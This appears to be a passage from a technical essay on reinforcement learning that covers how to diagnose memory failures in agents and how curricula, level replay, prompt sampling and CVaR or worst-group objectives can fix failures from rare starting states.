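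If the setting was indeed about 0.9, the result narrows down the cause of the look back. The cue still affects MemoryDT's choice at the junction, shifting the balance between left and right by more than 8 points. A ball cue makes the network strongly favor right, as it should, but a key cue leaves left and right about even when it should favor left just as strongly. The network appears to retain the cue but combine it incorrectly with the arrangement, which fits the earlier finding that the cue feature did not reverse the turn in the same arrangement.

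This explanation is based on one network and one pair of inputs, and it does not identify which part of the computation is faulty. Patching also creates combinations of activations that never occur in real episodes, so a large effect can partly reflect how the network reacts to unfamiliar activations. Changing the cue in the environment avoids this problem, and here it gives broadly the same result.

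### When irrelevant history affects the agent

Memory can also carry information that the agent should ignore. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built ten kinds of video game, each with one version that shows everything relevant on the screen and another that hides part of it. In the fully visible version, an accurate estimate of future reward depends only on the current image.

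Wang and colleagues trained agents with seven memory architectures and calculated how strongly a small change to each past image would affect the value estimate at the end of a run. In every fully visible game, images from the first two thirds of the run had a significant influence on that estimate, even though the networks had a direct connection that let them bypass the memory. They call this effect "value smearing".

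Sensitivity to small changes might not matter in practice, so they also made larger ones. They added noise to one past image in recorded episodes, and in a separate test they shuffled the first few observations. Both changes affected how the agents rated the actions relative to each other many steps later, and sometimes which action they rated highest. The shuffled episodes contained only images the agents had seen, so the effect must have come from their memory rather than from difficulty recognising a noisy image.

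An agent may also fail from a rare starting state because an unusual but irrelevant observation early in the episode disturbs its memory enough to change a later decision, even when the cue is present and the agent normally handles it well. To check for this in MiniGrid Memory, an evaluator could keep the cue the same and vary something harmless in the first few steps, such as the colour of the floor or a turn to the side and back. A good agent's choice at the junction should not change.

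The paired games also help to interpret an average score. Wang and colleagues define the Observability Gap as an agent's return in the fully visible version of a game minus its return in the partly hidden one. They define the Memory Bias as the return of an agent with memory minus that of an agent without it, both in the fully visible version, where memory provides no extra information. Two of their architectures, GDN and MinGRU, had nearly identical mean returns in the partly hidden games (0.469 and 0.471) because their differences on these two measures cancelled out. GDN's gap was smaller by 0.090, which suggests that it was better at recovering the hidden information, but its bias was lower by 0.091, so its memory did more harm to other parts of learning.

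### Information that is absent and information that is unused

The tests described so far can distinguish an agent that hasn't stored the cue from one that has stored it but doesn't use it. Recent work on recurrent networks suggests that the second case may be common, because a network can store an observation without learning to.

In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) gave agents recurrent networks with fixed random weights. They trained only the surrounding layers, including the ones that read the memory. These agents could recall information over hundreds of steps, and in most tasks they performed about as well as agents with trained recurrent weights.

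The simplest of their networks shows why this is possible. Its state at step t is

hₜ = Λhₜ₋₁ + Boₜ = Σ ΛᵏBoₜ₋ₖ,

where oₜ is the observation, B and Λ are fixed random matrices, and the sum runs over all earlier steps. Each observation leaves a trace that shrinks by a constant factor at every step. If the slowest-fading part of the state keeps 99% of its size per step, 37% of the cue's trace in that part remains after 100 steps. Nothing in this calculation depends on whether the cue is useful.

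A trace of this kind also eases the coordination problem described earlier, in which learning to store a cue and learning to use it each depend on the other. The trace already stores the cue, so the agent benefits as soon as it begins to read the memory correctly. However, earlier researchers found that agents with frozen recurrent networks failed on several counting tasks, where a fading trace of each observation may not be enough.

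An evaluator who sees a recurrent agent guessing in a T-maze therefore shouldn't assume that its memory is empty. The ForkWorld results support this. Yamin and colleagues also trained a recurrent network that was told the domain. It succeeded in only 78% of episodes, no more than the best recurrent network that had to infer the domain, while a memory-free network with the same information succeeded every time. Missing information can't explain the informed recurrent network's failures, and it may not be the main reason the other recurrent networks failed either.

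Agents built on language models often keep their memory as text or images that a separate program retrieves, which makes the distinction easier to check. In Tu's robot experiment, retrieval more than tripled the arm's success rate, so the retrieved material influenced its actions. When such an agent fails, the evaluator can check whether the necessary note existed, whether the program retrieved it, and whether the model acted on it. To test whether the model acted on the note, the evaluator can replace it with one that recommends a different action, which works the same way as swapping hidden states.

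In a gridworld, the evaluator can narrow down the cause by training a probe on the agent's memory at the junction, separately for each arrangement, and then running the agent once more with the cue visible throughout the episode.

| Can a probe read the cue or the correct turn? | Does the agent succeed with the cue in view? | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The agent does not store the cue, or loses it |
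| Yes | Yes | The agent stores the cue but does not use it from memory |
| Yes or no | No | The agent cannot combine the cue with the arrangement, or fails for a reason unrelated to memory |

The table gives only a first diagnosis. The probe may have missed information stored in a complicated form, and an agent that has never seen the cue from the junction may not know what to do with it there. Swapping memories between episodes helps check the second row. If the swap doesn't change which way the agent turns, the agent isn't using the stored information.

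### Replacing an old cue

An agent may use its memory well for one cue but fail when a later cue replaces it. In the Endless T-Maze, every corridor has a new cue, and an episode succeeds only if the agent gets through all the corridors. The table shows success rates over ten training runs from *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*. The corridors were either 10 squares long or of random lengths up to 10.

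| Agent's memory | One corridor, random length | Three corridors, random length | Three corridors, fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| FFM (traces that fade at set rates) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| SHM (learned strengthening and weakening) | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| GTrXL (transformer) | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| None | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

FFM and SHM agents remembered a single cue almost perfectly but failed when they had to replace it twice at unpredictable times. They did well when the corridors had a fixed length, so they could replace a cue when the timing was regular. The transformer was close to guessing even with a single cue, so its poor results with three cues are little evidence about its ability to replace them.

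The comparison shows that an architecture that can learn to keep a cue may fail to learn to replace one. Because each agent was trained and tested on the same number of corridors, it doesn't test how an agent trained on one corridor would behave in the next.

Following an outdated cue also doesn't fully explain the failures. An agent that obeyed the first cue at all three junctions would succeed in 25% of episodes, those where the next two cues happened to match it, and one that guessed at every junction would succeed in 12.5%. FFM's 0.00 and SHM's 0.06 are lower than both. Random corridor lengths may make it hard to know when to turn, since the memory-free agent scored well below 50% with only one corridor.

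Splitting the results by whether the old and new cues agree would help to separate these causes, which the overall success rate cannot distinguish. At the second junction, the cues agree half the time. An agent that can't replace its memory should turn correctly when they agree and incorrectly when they differ, whereas an agent that has trouble finding the junction should fail equally often in both conditions.

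The paper attributes the LSTM's success to its forget gate, which learns when to clear the memory. A plain recurrent network without gates succeeded in fewer settings, and a GRU, which has simpler gating, fell between the two. These comparisons support the explanation, though the networks also differ in other ways.

A second task, Color-Cubes, requires more than clearing the memory. The agent has to remember the positions of three coloured cubes. Cubes sometimes jump to a new square, so the agent must update one position and keep the others. All five agents, including the LSTM, had a success rate of zero.

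## Training more often on the starting states that fail

Once an evaluator knows that an agent fails from a particular starting state, the obvious remedy is to begin more training episodes there. Training then draws starting states from a new distribution ν instead of μ, and raises

J_ν = Σ ν(s) V(s).

A starting state's share of the gradient is proportional to ν(s). In the two-option example, the learning time was inversely proportional to the state's probability, so raising a state from 0.1% to 10% of training episodes would let the agent learn the right choice there 100 times faster.

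Raising the state's starting probability from 0.001 to 0.1 also means that a small mean shortfall rules out a large shortfall from that state. If no shortfall is negative and training ends with a mean shortfall of 0.01 under ν, the shortfall from that state is at most 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. With the original probability, the bound was 0.01/0.001 = 10, which is too large to rule out any possible shortfall.

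### When the best policy stays the same

If a single policy is optimal from every starting state, a new start distribution ν changes the speed of learning but not its target. That policy maximises the average for any ν. If ν also gives some probability to every state that μ includes, any policy that maximises J_ν must be optimal from all of those states, so it also maximises J. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) relies on this fact for agents that observe everything.

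The T-maze without a cue, where the target is on the left in 60% of episodes, doesn't meet the condition because the agent can't tell the two starts apart. Always turning left is optimal, but it fails whenever the target is on the right. Suppose the trainer then puts the target on the right in 70% of training episodes. The agent learns to turn right every time, and its success rate in the original task falls from 60% to 40%. A method that kept training more often on the starts that fail would then favour left-hand targets again, and the agent would alternate between always turning left and always turning right.

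Weighting each episode by μ(s)/ν(s) in the update restores the original objective but cancels the extra emphasis on the failing state. The only remaining benefit is a less noisy gradient estimate for that state.

The network must also be able to represent a full solution. In MiniGrid Memory, a simple threshold rule can succeed from any three of the four starting states, but not from all four. If the failing state's share of training rises from 25% to 40%, the best such rule succeeds from that state but fails from one of the others, so the success rate under the original distribution is still 75%.

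### Broader resets and starts near the goal

The simplest change is to draw starting states uniformly, or from a wider set than the task uses. Kakade and Langford proved in 2002 that a well-chosen restart distribution can improve both training and final performance, and suggested a more uniform one.

A wide distribution of starting states isn't enough when success is rare. Florensa and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on two tasks, placing a ring on a peg and inserting and turning a key, and rewarded it only for finishing. When its starting positions were spread uniformly within 40 cm of the target, the arm succeeded about 10% of the time with the ring and 2% with the key, and only from positions where the task was nearly complete.

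In a simpler maze, training with uniform starts sometimes produced agents that could reach the goal from only one side. Early in training, a batch contains very few successes. If they all come from the same side, the update trains the agent to move in the same direction from every position.

A reverse curriculum begins near the goal and moves the starts further away as the agent improves. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey, traces the idea to Asada and colleagues, who arranged the stages by hand. The version by Florensa and colleagues generates them automatically:

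1. Begin with a list that contains one state in which the task is complete.
2. Take random actions from the states on the list, 50 steps at a time, until 10,000 states have come up. Keep 200 of them at random.
3. Add 100 useful starts from earlier rounds, so that the agent doesn't forget them.
4. Train the agent from these 300 starts for five rounds of policy updates.
5. Keep the starts from which it succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time, and return to step 2.

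With this curriculum the arm learned both manipulation tasks from a wide range of distant starts. Learning was slower when the list also kept starts that the agent had mastered or never solved. In the maze, Florensa and colleagues were able to measure the success rate across the state space and directly pick starts with intermediate success rates. This worked even better but needed orders of magnitude more experience.

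*Automated curriculum generation for Policy Gradients from Demonstrations* (2019) takes the intermediate stages from recorded demonstrations instead of from random walks. With either source, the agent can overfit to the starting states it currently trains on. *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reduces this risk by training several policies, each with its own critic, and periodically exchanging the critics.

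In memory tasks, an agent that starts at the junction hasn't seen the cue, so training from there would teach it to guess. The trainer can instead shorten the corridor, or feed the agent the recorded observations from the beginning of an episode before it takes control. A curriculum that grows from one completed episode also never reaches the starts with the other cue, because random actions can't turn a key cue into a ball cue. In MiniGrid Memory, the curriculum would need a separate goal state for each of the four starting states.

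### Replaying levels by score

Many simulators generate each starting state from a number, and researchers call the result a level. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, introduced a method, PLR, that needs no control over the generator. Before each episode it either draws a new level or replays one the agent has already played. Afterwards it scores the level by the average size of the advantage estimates, ignoring their sign, which measures how wrong the critic was. PLR replays level i with probability

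P(i) = (1 − ρ) · rᵢ^(−1/β) / Σ rⱼ^(−1/β) + ρ · (c − Cᵢ) / Σ (c − Cⱼ),

where rᵢ is the level's rank by score (1 for the highest), c is the number of episodes so far and Cᵢ is the episode in which the level last came up. The second term favours levels that have waited longest, because their scores describe an older policy.

In the main experiments, ρ and β were both 0.1, so the exponent is −10 and the top-ranked level gets about 90% of the replays until its score drops. Later versions, such as the one in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), keep a buffer of fixed size and discard the lowest-scoring levels.

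On Procgen, a set of 16 generated games with 200 training levels each, PLR raised the mean return on unseen levels by 28% over uniform sampling. The improvement was statistically significant in ten games. PLR improved on uniform sampling only when it used both terms of the formula. In one family of MiniGrid mazes, an agent that trained on 6,000 levels chosen by PLR beat one that sampled uniformly from all of the about 4 billion possible levels.

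PLR gives a low score to a level that the agent always fails, because the critic learns to predict the failure accurately. Jiang and colleagues intend this, so that the agent practises levels it sometimes solves and gains skills that may carry over to harder ones. If those skills don't carry over, the failing level gets hardly any extra practice.

### Regret, learnability and three starting states

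Choosing levels by regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return, would give such a level a high priority. PAIRED, a method from 2020, estimates regret using a second agent, the antagonist. A third network generates the levels, and its reward is the antagonist's return minus the main agent's. It gets no reward for an impossible level, because both agents fail.

When the generator and the agent are at an equilibrium, neither can gain by changing its policy alone. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) restate in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that, under certain conditions on the reward, an agent at such an equilibrium can solve every solvable level. However, training is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium.

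PLR originally had no such guarantee. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) provides one for a modified version, now called Robust PLR, which scores new levels but updates the policy only on replayed ones. A further extension, ACCEL, creates new levels by making small random changes to high-scoring ones.

Rutherford and colleagues instead score levels by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. The same factor appears in the two-option gradient. Their method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), typically runs the agent on 5,000 random levels after every 50 training updates and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. Half of each training batch comes from these levels and half from new random ones.

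The scores differ most for starting states that the agent never solves. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. Suppose also that the agent's success rates from three starting states are 1, 0.5 and 0, and that the critic predicts these rates exactly. The last two columns both show the third state, first if it is solvable and then if it is impossible.

| Score | Success rate 1 | Success rate 0.5 | Success rate 0, solvable | Success rate 0, impossible |
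|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learnability, p(1 − p) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Critic's mean error (PLR) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure rate, 1 − p (worst case) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| True regret | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Learnability and PLR pick the second start. Worst-case sampling picks the third even if it is unsolvable, while true regret picks it only if it is solvable. PLR makes the same choice as learnability here because the critic's absolute error is 1 − p with probability p and p with probability 1 − p, which averages 2p(1 − p).

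Real critics are much less accurate. Rutherford and colleagues collected 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, spread evenly over the range of success rates, and compared PLR's two usual estimates of regret with learnability. The estimate that uses only the critic's underestimates correlated weakly with learnability, and the one that compares the highest return so far with the critic's prediction did not correlate with it at all. Both gave high scores to some levels that the agent had already mastered.

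The same study tested true regret by sampling levels according to 1 − p and leaving out the impossible ones. This matched SFL. When the impossible levels were included, the same score did badly because they scored highest. Regret methods therefore seem to be weak in this task because of how they estimate regret, rather than because of regret itself.

None of these scores would help much with MemoryDT's look back. The agent succeeds every time, so its learnability is zero, and its regret is only 0.0073 with the 245-step limit. Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the return for tasks without a clear success or failure, but this variance is also zero for an agent that always takes the same detour.

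SFL can also miss a level by never drawing it. If a starting state comes up once in 10,000 levels, a pool of 5,000 has a 39% chance of containing it. Mead and colleagues studied mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both, but in a few the door blocks the only path. On test mazes that all required the key, SFL did poorly and PLR with its usual scores did extremely poorly.

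PLR improved considerably with the new score, which compares the best outcome the critic expected at any point in an episode with what the agent went on to achieve. The score is therefore high when the agent reaches a promising position and then wastes it. To avoid impossible levels, the score is set to zero for any level the agent has never solved, but this also excludes solvable levels that it always fails. Generating the maze piece by piece as the agent explored worked even better, but training took about four times as long.

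*TRACED* (2025) adds two signals to the regret estimate. The first is the error in predicting what happens next in the environment, and the second is a measure of how training on one level affects the agent's regret on others. The second could be useful when training on some starting states makes the agent worse on others.

### Comparisons on robots and physics tasks

The robot benchmark by Gilewicz and colleagues compares 14 curricula on five four-legged robots. For each robot, every curriculum uses the same learning algorithm and number of training steps. The table gives success rates for two robots, averaged over five training seeds. The random terrains have a quarter of the full difficulty, and the new terrains, such as stairs and trenches, are types that no method trained on.

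| Training terrains | Go1, random | Go1, new | Barkour, random | Barkour, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, full difficulty | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Uniform, one tenth of full difficulty | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Difficulty adjusted to success | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| Robust PLR | 45.9% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| PLR scored by learnability | 45.1% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45.2% |
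| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 27.1% |

The method in the third row is a simple curriculum that robotics engineers already use. It gives each group of robots one terrain in eleven versions, from flat to full difficulty. A group moves to a harder version when at least half of its robots succeed and to an easier one when they cover less than half the commanded distance. Once a group passes the hardest version, it moves to a random version, which also helps prevent the robots from forgetting the easier ones.

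Training on easy terrain did as well as this curriculum on random terrains but worse on new ones. The random test terrains were fairly easy, which probably helped. Training on the test distribution is not always the best way to do well on it. On terrains of full difficulty, the method that trained on exactly that distribution was not among the best on any of the five robots. The adjusted curriculum was among the best on four of them, with success rates of 43.5% on W01-TEK and 19.1% on Go1.

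No method was among the best on every robot and test. One variant of PAIRED, in which the two agents also learn to imitate each other, succeeded on only 0.2% of random terrains with the Go2 robot but had the best result on every test with Spot. PAIRED and its variants took almost twice as long to train as the other methods because they simulate the second agent.

A curriculum can also fail because the network has become harder to train. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) ran PLR on Kinetix, a large collection of generated physics tasks. On the most complex levels, PLR kept prioritizing levels that the agent seldom solved and that had low learnability. Meanwhile, the network's weights grew and its critic got worse at ranking outcomes.

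The researchers then limited the size of the weights and had the critic predict a distribution over ranges of values instead of a single number. Performance improved with PLR, SFL, ACCEL and plain random sampling, although the rules for choosing levels stayed the same. When they extended training on the simplest levels from 2 to 5 billion steps, the original agent's return fell over the added steps, while the modified agent's kept rising. The evidence covers one benchmark and one learning algorithm, but it is a reason to check the network before blaming the choice of starting states.

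### A starting state that the agent never solves

If every episode from a starting state earns the same reward, that state contributes nothing to the gradient, so raising ν(s) does not help. If the success rate p is small but positive, extra practice helps, though the first success takes about 1/p episodes. In a two-way choice, such as the turn in MiniGrid Memory, an agent that samples its actions will usually try the other option now and then. A long sequence of correct actions is much harder to find by chance.

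Suppose an agent has to make ten correct choices in a row, with three options each time. An agent that chooses at random succeeds once in 59,049 episodes. If it starts with only the last choice left to make, it succeeds once in three. Once it has learned that choice, the trainer can move the start back by one, and the chance of success is again about one in three. At each of the ten stages, the agent should first succeed after about three episodes, although it needs more to learn the choice reliably.

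Demonstrations help because the supervised gradient doesn't vanish when the agent almost never takes the right action. They also provide a series of intermediate states from which training episodes can start.

The trainer can also force exploration, for example by making the agent turn left at the junction in some episodes. A policy-gradient method then has to correct for the forced action by multiplying the update by the agent's own probability of taking it, divided by the trainer's probability of forcing it. If the agent would turn left 0.1% of the time and the trainer always forces it to, the correction divides the update by 1,000 and removes the benefit. The trainer can avoid this problem by treating the successful episode as a demonstration.

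A novelty reward lets the agent choose its own actions but changes which ones it tends to try. In Malegaonkar and colleagues' narrow-view memory task, this was enough for agents performing at chance level to learn to look for the cue.

### Prompts as starting states

When a language model trains with GRPO, each prompt is a starting state. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, uses dynamic sampling, which discards any group of responses that all have the same reward and keeps drawing prompts until the batch is full.

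On average, the update points in the same direction as before, because the discarded groups would have contributed nothing to it. It is less noisy because more groups contribute. But the model still has to generate the discarded responses. If 58.77% of groups have identical rewards, as *EP-GRPO* reported, the model has to generate about 2.4 times as many responses to fill a batch.

Dynamic sampling does little for a prompt that the model almost always fails. DAPO discards most of that prompt's groups, and the prompt's share of the total gradient does not increase. Skipping such prompts in advance saves computation but may exclude solvable ones. More than half of the excluded prompts that Chakma and colleagues retested were solvable. The trainer should therefore retry skipped prompts from time to time, as PLR's waiting term ensures for levels.

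Methods from 2025 and 2026 make these prompts usable for training by sampling more responses, supplying part of a solution, or adding a correct response from another source. If the success rate is 2%, sampling 128 responses instead of 8 raises the chance of at least one success from 15% to 92%. This takes 16 times as much computation for that prompt, and it would hardly help if the success rate were one in a million.

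A prompt that includes the first half of a correct solution is an intermediate start, like starting with the ring already on the peg. If it raises the success rate to 30%, then 94% of groups of eight attempts will contain both successes and failures. The trainer then has to shorten the supplied part and finish training without it, because a model that can complete a solution may still be unable to begin one.

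Adding a correct response from another source to the group gives the model a success to learn from, but it raises the same problem as forcing an action, because the model would almost never have produced that response itself. Supervised training on the response is again the simpler choice.

### Retraining on a list of failures

A failure search finds starting states from which the agent fails. The trainer can identify the condition these states share, draw new starting states that meet it, and mix them with starting states drawn from μ. If half of the training episodes still start from μ, every original starting state keeps at least half of its probability. The mean shortfall under μ is then at most twice the mean shortfall under the mixture, provided that no shortfall is negative.

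Even so, the agent may forget what it could already do. In the robot experiment *FailPoint-X*, the policy that had learned to recover from failures did worse than the original policy from ordinary starts. Obando-Ceron and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained agents on small Kinetix levels, then medium ones, then small ones again. The unmodified agent lost much of what it had gained on medium levels, even though PLR kept its buffer of old levels throughout.

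In the two-context model of Schaul and colleagues, training more often on one context helps the agent improve there but can make it worse in the other. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time in context 2. If context 1 comes up ten times as often as context 2, the success rate below which the agent gets worse in context 1 drops from about 15% to about 1.3%. But once its success rate in context 1 passes about 5%, it starts getting worse in context 2. A trainer who raises the frequency of a failing start should therefore also measure success from the other starts, and lower the frequency again once the gap has closed.

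Impossible starting states waste a larger share of training as the agent improves. Suppose that 5% of starting states are impossible, that the agent fails from the others 2% of the time, and that the trainer samples each state in proportion to its failure rate. The impossible states then take up 72% of training. If the agent's failure rate on the others falls to 0.5%, the impossible states take up 91%. In a gridworld, a shortest-path search can identify the impossible states so that they can be removed before training. In other environments, the trainer can limit attempts from each unsolved state and try it again after the agent has improved.

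The agent may also learn the listed starts without learning to handle others like them, as one of Uesato and colleagues' humanoid agents did. The trainer should keep some of the failures out of training, test the agent on them, and then run a new search. Neither step is necessary in MiniGrid Memory with four starting states, because an agent that has memorised the right route from all four has fully solved the task.

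When training episodes no longer come from μ, the learning curve also stops measuring performance on μ. SFL fills about half of each batch with levels that the agent solves only some of the time, so the training success rate can stay well below 100% while the agent improves. It can also rise merely because the sampler has run out of difficult levels. Separate evaluation episodes avoid both problems if their starts are drawn from μ and the results table has a row for each known failure.

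## Changing the objective so that a partial solution pays less

Extra practice from a failing starting state makes the agent learn faster there, but it doesn't change how much reward the agent gains by solving it. In MiniGrid Memory with a limit of 245 steps, taking the direct route instead of looking back gains 0.0073 per episode, however many episodes begin in that state. The trainer can also change what training maximises, either by scoring the agent mainly on its worst starting states or by changing the task so that a partial solution loses more reward.

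### From the mean to the worst case

Ordinary training maximises the mean return, J = Σ μ(s) V(s). The opposite extreme is to maximise the lowest value, min V(s), and ignore every other starting state. CVaR, the mean over the worst fraction α of starting states, lies between the two. It equals

CVaR_α = min Σ ν(s) V(s),

where the minimum runs over all start distributions ν with ν(s) ≤ μ(s)/α for every s. CVaR is therefore the agent's mean return under the least favourable start distribution that makes no state more than 1/α times as common. With α = 0.1, it gives a guaranteed mean return for any user whose episodes begin in each state at most ten times as often as they did in training. CVaR equals J when α = 1, and it equals the worst case when α is no larger than the probability of the worst state.

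If an agent always fails from one of 64 equally likely starting states, that state has a weight of 1.6% in the mean, 15.6% in CVaR at the 10% level and 100% in the worst case. Once the agent solves it, CVaR and the worst-case objective shift that weight to whichever states are now the worst, so the trainer doesn't have to adjust the start distribution by hand.

### Bad starting states and bad luck

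Most research on CVaR in reinforcement learning applies it to the returns of single episodes, so the worst tenth includes episodes in which the agent was merely unlucky.

CVaR over episodes does not help against partial solutions if success earns 1 and failure earns 0. For an agent that fails in a fraction q of episodes, its value at level α is 1 − q/α, or 0 if q is larger than α. This depends only on the average failure rate, so a policy with a lower mean return never scores higher. Suppose one agent fails at random in 5% of episodes from every starting state, and another always fails from 5% of the states. At the 10% level, both have a CVaR over episodes of 0.5, but the CVaR over starting states is 0.95 for the first agent and 0.5 for the second.

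*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) uses the second version and applies CVaR to the expected return in each task. The tasks differ in some hidden way, such as the weight of a robot's body.

### The CVaR policy gradient

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the usual method for single episodes. Each update has five steps:

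1. Run N episodes with the current policy and record their returns Rᵢ.
2. Sort the returns and let v be the one in position αN (rounded up), counting from the lowest.
3. Keep only the episodes with a return of at most v.
4. For each of these, add up ∇log π(aₜ | hₜ) over its steps and multiply the sum by Rᵢ − v.
5. Add the results, divide by αN and move the network's weights in that direction.

Since Rᵢ − v is never positive, the update makes the worst episodes less probable and never directly reinforces a good one. Subtracting v is essential because without it, if all returns were positive, the update would make the worst episodes more probable. In ordinary training the better episodes would outweigh this effect, but here the algorithm has discarded them.

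Tamar and colleagues tested the method on Tetris with α = 0.05 and 1,000 games per update. The resulting policy had a higher CVaR but a lower mean score than a policy trained on the mean. It avoided building deep, narrow wells, which score highly when the right piece fills them but raise the stack. The risk in Tetris comes from the order in which the pieces arrive, so this result is evidence that CVaR training makes a policy more cautious, but not that it teaches a missing skill.

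CVaR over starting states has a simpler gradient. The policy affects how well the agent does from each state but not how often episodes begin there. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the gradient is then the ordinary one, restricted to the worst states:

∇CVaR_α = (1/α) Σ μ(s) ∇V(s), summed over the worst fraction α.

They also prove that the algorithm can subtract any baseline without biasing the estimate, so a trainer can use PPO with its usual critic. To find the worst states, the trainer runs one or more episodes from each state in the batch and compares the averages. The trainer then updates on all the episodes from those states, including successful episodes.

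### EPOpt

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) applied CVaR to simulated robots whose torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia changed between episodes. The policy doesn't observe these parameters, so they are a hidden part of the starting state. For each update, EPOpt draws 240 sets of parameters, runs one episode with each and passes the worst fraction ε of the episodes to an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm. Because each set gets only one episode, an easy robot can end up in the worst group by chance.

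The table shows returns for the hopper, a one-legged robot, over a grid of parameters. EPOpt trained on all episodes for the first 100 updates and on the chosen fraction for the next 100.

| Training | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot with average parameters | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| Varied robots, all episodes | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
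| Varied robots, worst half | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| Varied robots, worst fifth | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| Varied robots, worst tenth | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Varied robots, worst twentieth | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Varying the robots produced the largest improvement. Training on the worst tenth of episodes then more than doubled the 10th percentile and lowered the mean by 5%. The 5th percentile rose much less, so the hopper still did badly with some parameters. Training on the worst half didn't help. The 10th percentile fell again with the worst twentieth, possibly because each update used only 12 episodes.

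### When few episodes reach the tail

At α = 0.05, the standard CVaR method discards 95% of its episodes, and it can also stop learning entirely. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) points out that if more than a fraction α of episodes share the lowest return, every episode in the tail has a return equal to the cutoff (Rᵢ = v) and the gradient is zero. An agent that earns nothing in 10% of its episodes would therefore learn nothing from CVaR at the 5% level. In one of the paper's mazes, up to 90% of episodes ended with the same low return. The paper calls this problem "blindness to success" because the algorithm ignores the successful episodes that the agent could have learned from.

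Their remedy is to start with α = 1 and lower it gradually, while drawing harder conditions more often. The first 100 updates of EPOpt have a similar purpose. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) warns that this approach can fail if the policy with the best CVaR is very different from the one with the best mean, because training may get stuck near the best-mean policy.

Return capping, their alternative, keeps every episode but lowers any return above a cap C to C. They prove that if C is the α-quantile of the returns under the best CVaR policy, maximising the mean of the capped returns also maximises CVaR. In MiniGrid Memory, the best policy earns 0.978 from every starting state, so the cap would be 0.978 and would never lower a return. Return capping would then be the same as ordinary training, and the look back would be just as hard to unlearn.

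*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds a second gradient to CVaR policy optimization, based on a critic that predicts quantiles of the return and can learn from every episode. Luo and Delage tested the method in a maze with a short, risky path and a long, safe one, where only about two of the 20 episodes in each update fell in the tail. The standard CVaR method failed to learn a reasonable policy. Return capping earned high returns but did not find the safe path with every training seed, while the new method found it reliably. It is not known whether the new method's quantile updates always converge. The risk in this maze came from a random penalty on the short path, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method closes gaps between starting states.

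The 2023 study by Greenberg and colleagues is more relevant to CVaR over hidden tasks. Training only on the worst 5% of tasks in each batch failed in every environment with the simulated cheetah. Sampling hard tasks more often, and training on every sampled task, raised CVaR in all 18 comparisons with the original algorithms and raised the mean in five. For a cheetah with varying mass, this method raised CVaR from 1,072 to 1,259, while training only on the worst 5% gave 38.

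Their sampler adjusts the parameters of a chosen family of distributions, and this family can be too simple. In MiniGrid Memory, an agent that never turns left fails from two starting states, which differ in both the cue and the arrangement. A sampler that set the probabilities of the cue and the arrangement separately could not concentrate on both states at once.

Another approach is to estimate the tail from less extreme returns. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) fits a statistical model of extreme values to the returns beyond a threshold. The resulting policies for hedging financial risk lost less in extreme scenarios than policies trained on the standard estimate. The method needs moderate losses to be informative about severe ones, which is unlikely when the agent turns the wrong way because of a single starting state. *Tail-Influence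 Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measures the CVaR of a finished policy by allocating more of a fixed evaluation budget to the parts of a process whose uncertainty affects the tail most.

### Worst-group training in supervised learning

Classifiers can have the same kind of gap. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained networks to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where waterbirds usually appeared in front of water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. Their method minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss, instead of the average loss. It keeps a weight for each group, increases the weight exponentially with the group's loss, rescales the weights to sum to 1 and multiplies each example's gradient by its group's weight.

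The table gives test accuracy on the worst group. The CelebA task is to classify hair colour, and the MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, standard settings | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Worst-group loss, standard settings | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Average loss, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
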